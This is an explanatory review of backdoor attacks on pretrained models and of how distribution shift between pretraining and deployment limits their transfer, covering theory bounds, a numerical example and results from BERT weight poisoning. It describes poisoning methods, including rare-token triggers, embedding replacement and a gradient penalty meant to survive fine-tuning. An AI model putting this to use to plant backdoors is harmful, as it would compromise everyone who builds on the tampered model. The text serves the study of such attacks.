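# How distribution shift between pretraining and deployment limits the transfer of backdoors, and what the i.i.d. assumption has to do with it

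## Backdoors in pretrained models and the ways pretraining data can differ from later data

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Backdoors are especially worrying in models that many people reuse, because one tampered model could carry the hidden behaviour into everything built on it. But the behaviour may weaken or vanish, because the people who reuse the model work with different data from the data the attacker used to plant it.

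### Who controls which stage

Developers usually train a modern model in two rounds. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, much of it without labels. In adaptation, someone adjusts the pretrained model to a particular job, the downstream task, using far fewer examples. The adapted model is then used on new inputs. *Graph Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of general-purpose models for networks and molecules, formulates the two rounds as two minimisations. Pretraining looks for the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that give the lowest loss (a score for how badly the model does) on the pretraining data. Adaptation starts from those weights and lowers a different loss on different data. In this scheme only the weights pass from pretraining to adaptation, so a backdoor from pretraining can reach the adapted model only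 through them.

Much of the research concerns encoders. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. A small output layer then turns the embedding into an answer such as "stop sign". *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image encoders, treats backdoors in encoders as a severe threat because the same embeddings can serve many tasks.

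Different people control pretraining and deployment. Developers who pretrain large models scrape data from many public sources, and outsiders can sometimes tamper with those sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an attacker who buys web domains that a published dataset links to and replaces their content. An attacker can also pretrain a model and offer it for download. Poisoning means altering the training data, or the training itself, so that the model learns a backdoor. Downstream developers then choose a model, adapt it on their own data and deploy it, and the attacker normally has no control over these steps.

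Studies differ in what the attacker knows about the model's later use, which matters when comparing their results. In *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024) give the attacker full control of pretraining but no information about the downstream data or the adaptation method. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) also keep the attacker away from the downstream training, but they let the attacker anticipate the kind of task and collect a small set of similar data, which is a considerable advantage. For example, if the model will detect pneumonia, the attacker may gather some public chest X-rays.

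Nearly all the evidence on transfer comes from researchers' own experiments. Vassilev and colleagues list real poisoning incidents, but none was a backdoor in a pretrained model. The targets were a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from new input after release.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard small example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a classifier on ordinary photographs of US traffic signs and on some photographs of stop signs that had a yellow Post-it note on them and were labelled "speed limit". The model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the note as speed limits, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by less than 1%. The note is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and adding the mislabelled photographs to the training data is the poisoning.

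Those two results correspond to the two measurements the literature relies on. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a user would reject a model that did badly on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer.

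The attack success rate can overstate how well an attack works, because some triggered inputs may already belong to the target class, and a model with no backdoor would also put them there. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the model keeps out of the target class without the trigger and puts into it with the trigger. The two measures can differ greatly. On tissue images with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, an older attack called Latent Backdoor had an attack success rate of 57% and a flip rate under 2%.

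### Three forms of adaptation

A downstream developer can keep most of a pretrained model unchanged or change all of it, and this choice determines how much of the attacker's modification remains.

Linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only a new output layer, is the adaptation method that takes the least compute. The encoder then gives every input, with or without the trigger, the same embedding as before. However, a frozen encoder cannot adjust to unfamiliar data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) identifies fine-grained tumour segmentation and rare disease detection as tasks where this is a limitation, and where developers often have to retrain part or all of the encoder.

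Fine-tuning all weights removes that limit. It takes more computing power and memory than linear probing but usually gives better accuracy. In one comparison in *Attention to the Burstiness in Visual Prompt Tuning!* (2025), an image model reached 79.32% with a new output layer alone and 88.54% with full fine-tuning. So a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor may still choose the method most likely to damage it, simply to get better accuracy.

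A third option is a prompt, which here means a small set of learned numbers rather than a written instruction. The developer adds these numbers to the input, or to the computation inside the model, while the encoder's own weights stay frozen. For images, the prompt can be a single fixed change applied to every picture. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) points out that some versions work even when the developer can only send queries to the model over the internet. For graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, Lyu and colleagues study one method that attaches a small learned graph to each input graph and another that reweights the nodes' embeddings before combining them. Prompting does not have to reduce accuracy. The prompt method proposed in *Attention to the Burstiness in Visual Prompt Tuning!* beat full fine-tuning in the same comparison, with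 far fewer learned numbers. Prompting leaves a backdoored encoder's weights unchanged, but it can change what reaches the encoder, including the trigger.

### The i.i.d. assumption and the held-out test

Standard learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that one example carries no information about the next, and that all examples, in training and in use, come from the same distribution. A distribution specifies which inputs and labels occur and how often.

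Under this assumption, a developer can estimate a model's error on the whole population by setting some examples aside before training and measuring the finished model's error on them. Because those examples had no part in shaping the model, they work like the respondents in an opinion poll. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), about 10,000 examples are enough to place the true error rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size.

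Testing on held-out data measures a model's error only on the kind of data in the held-out set. Gu and colleagues suppose a cautious user who checks the delivered model on private held-out data and accepts it only if its accuracy is above a set threshold. The backdoored sign classifier passes because ordinary street photographs hardly ever show a stop sign with a yellow note on it. The measurement is correct, since the classifier's error on ordinary photographs is low.

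The same limit applies to the attacker, who can also hold out some triggered photographs and use the attack success rate on them as a sound estimate for more photographs from the same triggered distribution. The triggered distribution is the distribution of inputs that results from adding the trigger to ordinary inputs from a given context, where a context is one combination of data source, classes, task and training objective. When someone reuses the model in a new context, the triggered distribution changes too, so the attacker's test measured the success rate on the wrong distribution.

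The result may still hold, but there is no general reason to expect it to without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs in a world where the two names swap overnight. The pictures look the same as before, but the classifier's previously correct answers are now wrong. Learning theory has formal bounds for distributions that are related in a specified way, but the i.i.d. assumption alone does not guarantee that a result will carry over from one context to another.

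### Three differences between contexts

Writing about graphs, Lyu and colleagues name three differences between pretraining and downstream use that make it hard for a backdoor to carry over: semantic space, structural patterns and learning objective. Work on graph models unrelated to attacks describes the same differences as obstacles to any kind of transfer. Wang and colleagues call them feature, structure and task heterogeneity, and *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) still lists this sort of heterogeneity among the core challenges. With a little care, the three categories can also be applied to images and text.

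Semantic space is what the features and classes mean. In a citation network, a node's features describe a paper, for example by its title or abstract, while in a molecule they describe an atom. Features can differ even between datasets of the same kind. Cora and Pubmed are both citation networks, but Wang and colleagues note that Cora describes each paper with 1,433 numbers that mark keywords, while Pubmed uses 500 numbers that weight words by how distinctive they are. A trigger written as particular values in Cora's format has no meaning in Pubmed's until someone converts one format into the other, and the conversion may not preserve the trigger. Classes can differ too, as "speed limit" is a class for a sign classifier but not for a model that sorts animals.

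Structural patterns are how the parts of an input are arranged or connected. Social and citation networks are full of triangles and hubs with many neighbours, while molecules have rings and depend more on distant parts of the graph. These differences affect a trigger directly, because a graph encoder computes each node's embedding by mixing in the embeddings of its neighbours. If the same three-node trigger is attached to a busy hub and to the end of a sparse chain, the encoder mixes in different surroundings in each case. Similarly, a sign might fill the frame in one image dataset and occupy a small corner in another.

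The learning objective, meaning what training rewards, can differ between pretraining and the downstream task. Pretraining often uses no labels. A common method for graphs rewards the encoder for giving similar embeddings to two slightly altered copies of one graph and dissimilar embeddings to different graphs. The downstream task may instead reward correct classes for single nodes, correct predictions of missing links, or a correct label for a whole molecule. Pretraining may therefore reward the model for keeping features that are useless downstream, or fail to reward it for keeping useful ones.

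### The standard terms, and where they run out

Statisticians instead classify distribution shift by which part of the distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not, so P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before, so P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays fixed. This happens when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. In concept shift, the right label for the same input changes, as the word for a soft drink does between parts of the United States. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses a stricter definition of concept shift that also requires P(x) to stay the same.

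A change in structural patterns is mostly covariate shift, because the molecules or street scenes look different but the rule for labelling them can stay the same. A change in semantic space is harder to classify. If a given number in the input now stands for something else, the right label for the same list of numbers may change, which is concept shift. If familiar classes become rarer, that is label shift. Entirely new classes are neither, because label shift requires the pretraining data and the later data to share the same classes.

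The terms also require inputs that can occur in both the pretraining data and the later data. Concept shift compares the correct label for x before and after, which is impossible if x never occurred before. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two input distributions do not cover the same range, and it proposes a replacement. Cora and Pubmed have this problem in their raw formats, because each Cora input is a list of 1,433 numbers and each Pubmed input is a list of 500.

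A changed learning objective falls furthest outside the scheme. Lyu and colleagues say that all three differences challenge the i.i.d. assumption, but this is only loosely true of a changed objective. Someone could pretrain and fine-tune a model on the same graphs, with no shift in the inputs, and still change what counts as a good output. The attacker's test would then fail to carry over because it measured success at the pretraining objective.

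### Three ways for a planted effect to fail

One possibility is that the encoder no longer gives triggered inputs the embedding that the attacker planted for them. New features, new surroundings or a prompt can all move the embedding, even if no weights change.

An attack may also fail even if the encoder responds to the trigger by producing the planted embedding. The new output layer may assign that embedding to a class the attacker did not intend, or the new task may not include the intended class. Lyu and colleagues raise this difficulty against GCBA, an earlier attack on graph encoders that requires the attacker to know the downstream target class in advance. It is less of a problem for an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do.

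Further training can also overwrite the association between trigger and embedding. Fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights that hold the association, and none of the training examples reinforce it. Jin and colleagues cite the Latent Backdoor attack, which relies on some of the encoder's layers staying frozen. Its success rate was 99% under that condition and 0% when the downstream developer retrained every layer.

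The attack success rate can be equally low in all three cases, so researchers have to examine the embeddings to tell them apart. If the encoder still maps triggered downstream inputs to the planted embedding after adaptation, the attack failed because of the output layer or the classes. If the released encoder mapped them there but the fine-tuned encoder does not, further training overwrote the association. If the released encoder never mapped them there, the trigger did not survive the change of data, and the attack would have failed even with every weight frozen.

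## What learning theory says about a backdoor within one distribution and across two

A backdoor that passes the attacker's held-out test has generalised, because it works on triggered inputs that were not in the training data. Learning theory usually explains generalisation with the i.i.d. assumption. Whether poisoned data satisfy this assumption depends on which distribution is meant, so two theoretical papers that seem to disagree are both right. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that poisoned datasets violate the assumption, while *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomly poisoned data satisfy it.

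### Poisoned data as a mixture

Wang and colleagues suppose that every training example starts as an independent draw from the clean distribution. The attacker then picks each example with probability ρ, adds the trigger to the ones picked and changes their labels to the target class. Every example in the finished dataset is an independent draw from one mixture:

(1 − ρ) × clean distribution + ρ × triggered distribution

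The poisoned data are i.i.d. draws from the mixture but not from the clean distribution, and Yu and colleagues make clear in their proofs that they mean the comparison with the clean distribution.

The result depends on the attacker choosing at random which examples to poison. If the attacker poisons a fixed number of examples, the examples become slightly dependent, because when one is poisoned, the next is slightly less likely to be. This hardly matters in a large dataset. Choosing examples by their content, for instance only photographs taken in bright light, matters more, because the triggered training examples are then no longer a random sample of triggered inputs in general.

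Within one context, a backdoor generalises in the same way as anything else a model learns. In the poisoned traffic-sign data, the link between a yellow note and the label "speed limit" is a regularity, just like the link between a red octagon and the label "stop sign". With enough examples from this mixture of clean and triggered inputs, a flexible model becomes accurate on the mixture as a whole. It should therefore also do well on new triggered inputs, provided they make up a large enough share of the mixture.

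### Why rare poisoning weakens the guarantee

A model's error on the mixture is (1 − ρ) times its error on clean inputs plus ρ times its error on triggered inputs, where ρ is the fraction of the data that the attacker poisoned. Neither error can be negative, so the error on triggered inputs is at most the mixture error divided by ρ. If the mixture error is 1% and ρ is 20%, the model gets at most 5% of triggered inputs wrong. If ρ is only 1%, the model could have the same mixture error and still fail on every triggered input.

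The upper bound that Wang and colleagues prove has the same structure, with an extra term. They study two classes and measure how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the ideal ones. In the simplest case, where the loss is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, their bound becomes

error on triggered inputs ≤ (M + T) / ρ

M is the trained model's average distance from the ideal predictor for the mixture. For many standard learning methods, M shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

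T measures how much the clean and triggered inputs can overlap. In each class, some share of the clean inputs lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average, measured along the trigger's direction, and T is the larger of the two shares. More training data does not reduce it. Where triggered inputs look like ordinary inputs of the other class, even the ideal predictor has to split its probability between two labels, and the rarer the triggered examples are, the more probability it gives to the ordinary label. This is why T is also divided by ρ.

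The bound for clean inputs has the same numerator but a denominator of 1 − ρ, which is close to 1 when poisoning is rare. M stays at 0.2% and T at 0.04% throughout the table to isolate the effect of ρ.

| Share of data poisoned (ρ) | Upper bound on error, triggered inputs | Upper bound on error, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 24% | 0.24% |
| 0.2% | 120% | 0.24% |

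The last bound on triggered inputs is 100% or more, so it places no limit on the error. The theorem also requires the trigger's length to be at least four times the distance between the two class averages, measured along the trigger's direction. A trigger at right angles to the line between the averages always meets this condition.

Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that if triggered inputs fall where clean inputs are common, some error remains however much data the model trains on. The best trigger of a given length therefore points in the direction in which clean data vary least. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction can succeed, which helps explain why invisible triggers can work. Longer triggers also help. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, doubling the pixel value of a corner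 patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised accuracy on triggered images from 87% to 99%.

These results suggest that a backdoor may be hard to reuse on a different distribution, since how well a trigger works depends on the clean data around it. The trigger may rely on a direction in which clean pretraining data don't vary but downstream data do. For example, a corner that is always black in one image collection may contain sky, text or foliage in another.

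### Backdoors that leave the labels unchanged

Yu and colleagues study the clean-label attack, which is harder for the attacker. The attacker adds triggers only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Because every label is correct, a network can fit the data perfectly by recognising what the images show, without learning anything about the trigger.

Let q be the share of target-class training images that the attacker poisons. (Yu and colleagues call this share α, but Wang and colleagues use α for an unrelated exponent.) The share q is larger than ρ, the poisoned share of the whole dataset. For example, if a dataset has ten equally common classes and the attacker poisons 1% of its images, all in the target class, q is 10%.

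Yu and colleagues first limit the damage to ordinary performance:

error on clean inputs ≤ (4 − 2q)/(1 − q) × training error + a remainder

The training error is the error on the poisoned training set. The remainder grows with the number of classes and the size of the network, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The multiplier is about 4.2 when q is 10%, 6 when q is 50% and 22 when q is 90%. The bound holds for any trigger. The proof applies a classical result to a part of the poisoned dataset that still consists of i.i.d. draws from clean distributions.

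Their bound for triggered inputs needs three conditions on the trigger:

- The trigger hides the original content. A network trained on clean data gives triggered target-class images a low average probability of belonging to the target class. Call this probability e.
- The trigger is similar across classes. Any given set of trigger patterns is at most k times as likely on images from other classes as on target-class images. If every image gets the same trigger, k is 1.
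- The trigger works in nearly the same way with or without an image behind it. Take the difference between the poisoned network's and the clean network's scores for the target class. This difference changes on average by at most g when the input is the trigger alone instead of the trigger on an image.

Under these conditions, with high probability,

error on triggered inputs ≤ k × O( (L + complexity)/q + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nq)) + e + g + (k − 1)/k )

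L is the average training loss on the poisoned data, and the complexity term measures how flexible the networks are. The small number δ is part of the allowance for an unlucky sample. The O hides a constant factor, so the formula does not give a percentage, but it shows that the attacker needs low training loss, plenty of data, small e and g, and k close to 1. As in the other paper's bound, rare poisoning weakens the guarantee, here because the formula divides by q.

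The conditions on e and g work together. If the trigger hides what the image shows, the network needs some other feature to fit the poisoned images, and a trigger simple enough to serve as a shortcut provides one. Similarity across classes then lets the network apply the shortcut to images from classes that never carried the trigger in training.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned, a trigger that only hid the content had an attack success rate of 22%, one that only offered a shortcut reached 30%, and a combination of the two reached 93%. The first two attacks achieved little, since about 10% of the test images already belong to the target class. However, when Yu and colleagues doubled the permitted strength of the content-hiding trigger, it reached 80%, even though its pattern still varied considerably from image to image. An attack can therefore succeed without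 meeting all three of the conditions that suffice for a guarantee.

### A bound for two contexts

The bounds above assume that the triggered inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the theorem's premise. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) addresses the case where the distribution changes. The paper is about ordinary learning, such as training a spam filter on some people's email and then using it for someone else's, but the result applies to any classifier.

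They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for the correct labels. The classifier comes from some set of available classifiers, and there are two possible labels. Call the domains old and new. The bound uses two quantities besides the error on the old domain:

- D is the most that the disagreement rate between any two available classifiers can change when the inputs switch from old to new.
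- J is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single available classifier achieves.

The bound is then

new error ≤ old error + D + J

The proof needs only three steps. Let h be the classifier in use and h* the classifier that achieves the best joint error.

1. If h mislabels a new input, then either h* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree about it. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on new inputs.
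2. By the definition of D, this disagreement rate is at most D higher than the rate at which h and h* disagree on old inputs.
3. The two classifiers can disagree on an old input only if one of them is wrong about it. So their disagreement rate on old inputs is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.

The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus D plus J, where J is the sum of the two errors of h*. For example, if the old error is 2%, D is 10% and J is 3%, the new error is at most 15%.

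D counts only the differences between the distributions that some available classifier could react to. Ben-David and colleagues use it instead of the largest change in probability across all possible sets of inputs, because that measure also includes the other differences and nobody can estimate it reliably from samples. Unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate D if the set of classifiers is not too complex. Large neural networks can draw very intricate boundaries, though, so almost any systematic difference between two datasets can make D large. J is harder to estimate than D because it requires correct labels from both domains.

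### Where each difference enters the bound

The bound can be applied to a backdoor if the old domain contains triggered inputs from the pretraining context, the new domain contains triggered inputs from the downstream context, and the "correct" label in both is the output the attacker wants. The error in each domain is then 100% minus the attack success rate, measured in the attacker's own test for the old domain and downstream for the new one.

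D reflects a change in structural patterns, because two classifiers that nearly always agreed on the old triggered inputs may often disagree once the trigger has new surroundings. It also reflects changes in what the features mean, as long as the classifier can accept both kinds of input. If the formats differ, as they do for Cora and Pubmed, the inputs must first be converted, and D depends on the conversion chosen.

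A change in the intended output affects the bound through J. If the attacker wants the same class in both contexts, J is zero, because a classifier that always outputs that class makes no mistakes on either set of triggered inputs. At the opposite extreme, the triggered inputs stay the same but the attacker wants the other of the two classes downstream, so every classifier's two errors sum to 100% and J is 100%. If the intended class does not exist downstream, there is no correct label to measure errors against, so the bound does not apply.

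A classifier that always gives one answer would be useless to an attacker because any user would notice. One can account for clean accuracy by letting each domain contain both clean and triggered inputs. J then measures whether any single classifier can label ordinary inputs correctly and also respond to the trigger in both contexts. J may be well above zero if ordinary downstream inputs often contain something that resembles the trigger.

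The bound has no separate term for a change in the learning objective. It compares the errors of one fixed classifier on two distributions, and an encoder has no error on either until someone adds an output layer. Graph encoders have a separate bound, but for classifiers in general, a new objective affects the bound only through the classifier it produces.

The same goes for fine-tuning, which produces a different classifier. The attacker's earlier test did not measure the new classifier's old error. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean training images cut the attack success rate from 93% to 13%, although the images still came from CIFAR-10. In the bound, D and J were about zero, and the old error had risen to 87%.

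### A trigger on a number line

A model whose input is a single number is enough to show these effects. Suppose clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the trigger adds 3 to the input. The backdoor fires when the input exceeds 1.5, which means the model gives the attacker's output. Triggered inputs then have mean 3, and the backdoor fires on 98% of them and on only 1.7% of clean inputs. The variance and the length of the trigger match one setting in a simulation by Wang and colleagues, who used two-dimensional inputs.

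Now someone uses the model on data whose clean mean is −2. The trigger, the threshold and everything else stay the same. Triggered inputs now have mean 1, which is below the threshold, so only 24% of them activate the backdoor.

If the clean mean moves to +2 instead, triggered inputs have mean 5 and nearly all of them fire, but so do 76% of clean inputs. The attack success rate is high even though the backdoor no longer depends much on the trigger, and a user would probably notice that the model gives the same answer to most ordinary inputs. The flip rate reveals the problem because it excludes inputs that fire without the trigger, and it is 24% for both shifts.

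| Mean of clean inputs | Triggered inputs that fire | Clean inputs that fire | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 24% | almost none | 24% |
| 0 (pretraining) | 98% | 1.7% | 97% |
| +2 | almost all | 76% | 24% |

Small changes to the example give quite different results. If the downstream developer subtracts the dataset's average from every input, a common step in preparing data, the clean mean returns to 0 and the backdoor again fires on 98% of triggered inputs. A larger trigger also lets the backdoor tolerate more shift. If the trigger adds 5 and the threshold is 2.5, the backdoor fires on 76% of triggered inputs when the clean mean is −2, instead of 24%.

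The threshold of 1.5 is halfway between the clean and triggered means, which minimises mistakes if the two kinds of input are equally common in training. If only 1% of training inputs are triggered, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is about 2.27, and 85% of triggered inputs from the pretraining context activate the backdoor. Rarer poisoning therefore weakens the backdoor, but far less than dividing by ρ might suggest. For this trigger, T is about 29%, so dividing it by a ρ of 1% gives a bound far above 100%, which rules nothing out.

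### A lost guarantee and a demonstrated failure

The two shifts in the example have the same upper bound on the new error. Suppose the available classifiers are all rules that fire above some threshold, including those that always or never fire. J is zero, because the rule that always fires makes no mistakes on triggered inputs. Moving the triggered mean by 2 in either direction gives a D of 84%. Adding the old error of 1.7% gives a bound of 86%.

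The actual error is 76% when the mean moves down and almost zero when it moves up. The bound holds in both cases because it guarantees only that the backdoor fires on at least 14% of triggered inputs. It cannot distinguish a backdoor that mostly fails from one that nearly always fires, because D measures the size of a shift, not whether the shift helps or harms this classifier.

A large upper bound on the error removes the guarantee that the backdoor will transfer, but does not prove that it will fail, so a developer cannot rely on a large difference between datasets as protection. Showing that the backdoor fails requires measuring the attack success rate in the new context or proving a lower bound on the error.

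A large J is different from a large D in this respect. By definition, no available classifier has an old error and a new error that sum to less than J, so

new error ≥ J − old error

If the best joint error J is 90% and the backdoored classifier has an old error of 2%, its new error must be at least 88%. Ben-David and colleagues accordingly say that when J is large, nobody can hope to find a good classifier for the new domain by training only on the old one. This bound can prove that a backdoor will fail if its intended outputs conflict between the two domains and the classifier stays the same. The proof no longer holds if the downstream developer trains a new output layer, because that layer may assign the trigger to a different class and so change the old error as well.

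### What an attacker cannot guarantee in advance

Results on ordinary learning give reasons to doubt that a training method can make a backdoor transfer reliably when the attacker has no access to the downstream data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that has labelled examples from one distribution but only unlabelled examples from another. It examines three assumptions that might guarantee success: the inputs are similar, some available classifier has a low error on both distributions, and the shift is a covariate shift, so the correct label for a given input stays the same.

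They prove that success is not guaranteed if the inputs are not similar or if no classifier does well on both distributions, even when the other two assumptions hold. These results apply to every learning method that has no labelled examples from the new distribution. Covariate shift by itself gives little protection.

The same paper considers a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. It describes pairs of learning problems that look identical in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other. A learner therefore cannot tell from that data whether reweighting will help.

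More data does not easily solve the problem. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find settings where the learner can succeed with close to the minimum number of examples, most of which can be unlabelled and from the new distribution.

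None of this work is about backdoors. An attacker's problem is easier in one way, because a backdoor needs the same response to every triggered input, whereas an ordinary classifier has to learn many distinctions. But the attacker also has to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, and typically has less information than the learners in these theorems, who have unlabelled examples from the new distribution. Attackers who can collect data resembling the downstream data have some reason to believe the inputs are similar.

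The theorems are also about worst cases. A proof that no method always succeeds only needs to show that each method fails on some pair of distributions. The pairs that occur in practice may be much easier for an attacker, so the theorems do not predict the result for, say, a model pretrained on web photographs and used on traffic signs.

### How far class averages move

The general bound treats the classifier as a single unit, but a pretrained encoder and its output layer are trained separately. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025) analyse a case closer to this in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar inputs similar embeddings and different inputs dissimilar ones. Alvandi and Rezaei evaluate the encoder with a simple output layer that scores each class by the inner product of the input's embedding and the class's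 average embedding, then chooses the class with the highest score. The inner product is large when both embeddings are long and point in similar directions.

If no embedding is longer than R and each class average moves by at most s between pretraining and downstream use, the difference between two classes' scores can change by at most 2Rs, because each average contributes at most Rs. Common losses never change faster than the score difference, so they also change by at most 2Rs. For example, if R is 1 and s is 0.1, the loss changes by at most 0.2.

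Alvandi and Rezaei subtract this term in the printed inequality, which would mean that a larger shift gives a better guarantee. But they describe it in their discussion as a penalty that grows at most linearly with the shift. That reading fits the derivation, because the loss can rise or fall and an upper bound has to allow for a rise.

The analysis also covers classes that did not occur in pretraining. For each new class, it adds a penalty that grows with the distance between that class's average and the closest possible blend of the pretraining class averages. A new class that resembles a mixture of familiar ones therefore has a smaller penalty than one that doesn't.

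The same arithmetic can help explain when an output layer will still assign a planted embedding to the intended class. Suppose a trigger gives inputs an embedding whose score for the intended class is 0.5 higher than for any other class. If R is 1 and the class averages move by at most 0.1, that lead can shrink by no more than 0.2, so the layer still chooses the intended class. This assumes that the trigger still produces the same embedding. If the new data change that embedding, the lead may disappear even when the class averages stay the same.

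Alvandi and Rezaei tested their analysis on images without backdoors. They used versions of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the class averages moved further from their original positions.

Their results on a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches are less consistent. The measured shift was smallest for photographs (3.43), followed by paintings (4.65), cartoons (5.50) and sketches (7.72). With a contrastively trained encoder and class averages estimated from five labelled examples each, accuracy at telling two classes apart fell as the shift grew, from 77.2% for photographs to 65.4% for sketches. When the model had to choose among all seven classes, accuracy was highest for cartoons (36.7%) and lowest for paintings (23.6%), although cartoons had the larger shift. So even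 for ordinary images, the distance between class averages does not always predict which new context will be harder.

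## Text classifiers poisoned on one dataset and fine-tuned on another

An attacker may know what task a language model will be fine-tuned for without having the fine-tuning data. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) measured how much the missing data matters. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights that was then a common starting point for text classifiers.

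In the "full data knowledge" setting, the attacker poisons BERT with the same dataset that the victim uses later. In the "domain shift" setting, the attacker has only a dataset for a similar task from another source. In both settings, the victim then fine-tunes all the weights on clean data. The model, triggers and target class are also the same, so any difference in the results comes mainly from the attacker's data.

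They compared the settings on three tasks:

- Sentiment. The victim uses SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and the attacker wants the answer "positive". The substitutes are reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.
- Toxicity. The victim uses OffensEval, a set of social media posts, and the attacker wants "not toxic". The substitutes are Jigsaw, a set of online comments, and a separate collection from Twitter.
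- Spam. The victim uses emails from the company Enron, and the attacker wants "not spam". The substitute is Lingspam, which comes from a linguistics mailing list.

The triggers are rare letter strings such as "cf". Kurita and colleagues insert one into each SST-2 sentence, three into each OffensEval post and 30 into each Enron email. The texts average 11, 32 and 328 words respectively, so every task has about one trigger per 11 words.

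### How fine-tuning undoes an association

A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let P be the gradient of the poisoning loss, which is low when the model puts triggered inputs in the target class. Let F be the gradient of the victim's fine-tuning loss. A fine-tuning step of size η then changes the poisoning loss by about

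−η × (P · F)

The inner product P · F multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning the victim's task also strengthens the backdoor, and if it is negative, learning the task weakens it. For example, if a model has two weights, with P = (1, 2) and F = (2, −3), the inner product is 2 − 6 = −4, so a step of size 0.01 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.04.

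Kurita and colleagues add a penalty to the poisoning loss when its gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The penalty grows as the inner product becomes more negative, which steers training towards weights where the backdoor works and the victim's first fine-tuning steps don't weaken it. An attacker without the victim's data has to estimate the fine-tuning loss from a substitute dataset. If the two datasets change the weights in different directions, the penalty reduces conflict with updates from the substitute data rather than with the victim's actual updates.

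Before poisoning, Kurita and colleagues also replace the triggers' embeddings at BERT's input with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" and "excellent". A word that hardly ever occurs in the fine-tuning data receives almost no gradient, so its embedding stays nearly as the attacker left it. The rest of the model then responds to the trigger as it would to praise, and fine-tuning on any sentiment dataset should preserve that response.

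### Success with the victim's data and with substitutes

The success rates below are the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class. An untampered BERT also makes some of these errors, at rates of 4.2% on SST-2, 7.3% on OffensEval and 0.4% on Enron. The clean score for SST-2 is accuracy. For the other two datasets it is macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. "Full method" means the penalty and the new embeddings together.

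| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning: success | Clean score | Full method: success | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 91.5 | 100% | 92.3 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.5% | 83.1 | 100% | 92.2 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 100% | 90.8 | 100% | 92.3 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 100% | 91.4 | 100% | 92.4 |
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 99.2% | 78.3 | 100% | 79.3 |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 81.2 | 96.7% | 80.7 |
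| OffensEval | Twitter | 79.5% | 77.3 | 100% | 80.9 |
| Enron | Enron | 97.1% | 41.0 | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 97.3% | 41.0 | 60.5% | 68.8 |

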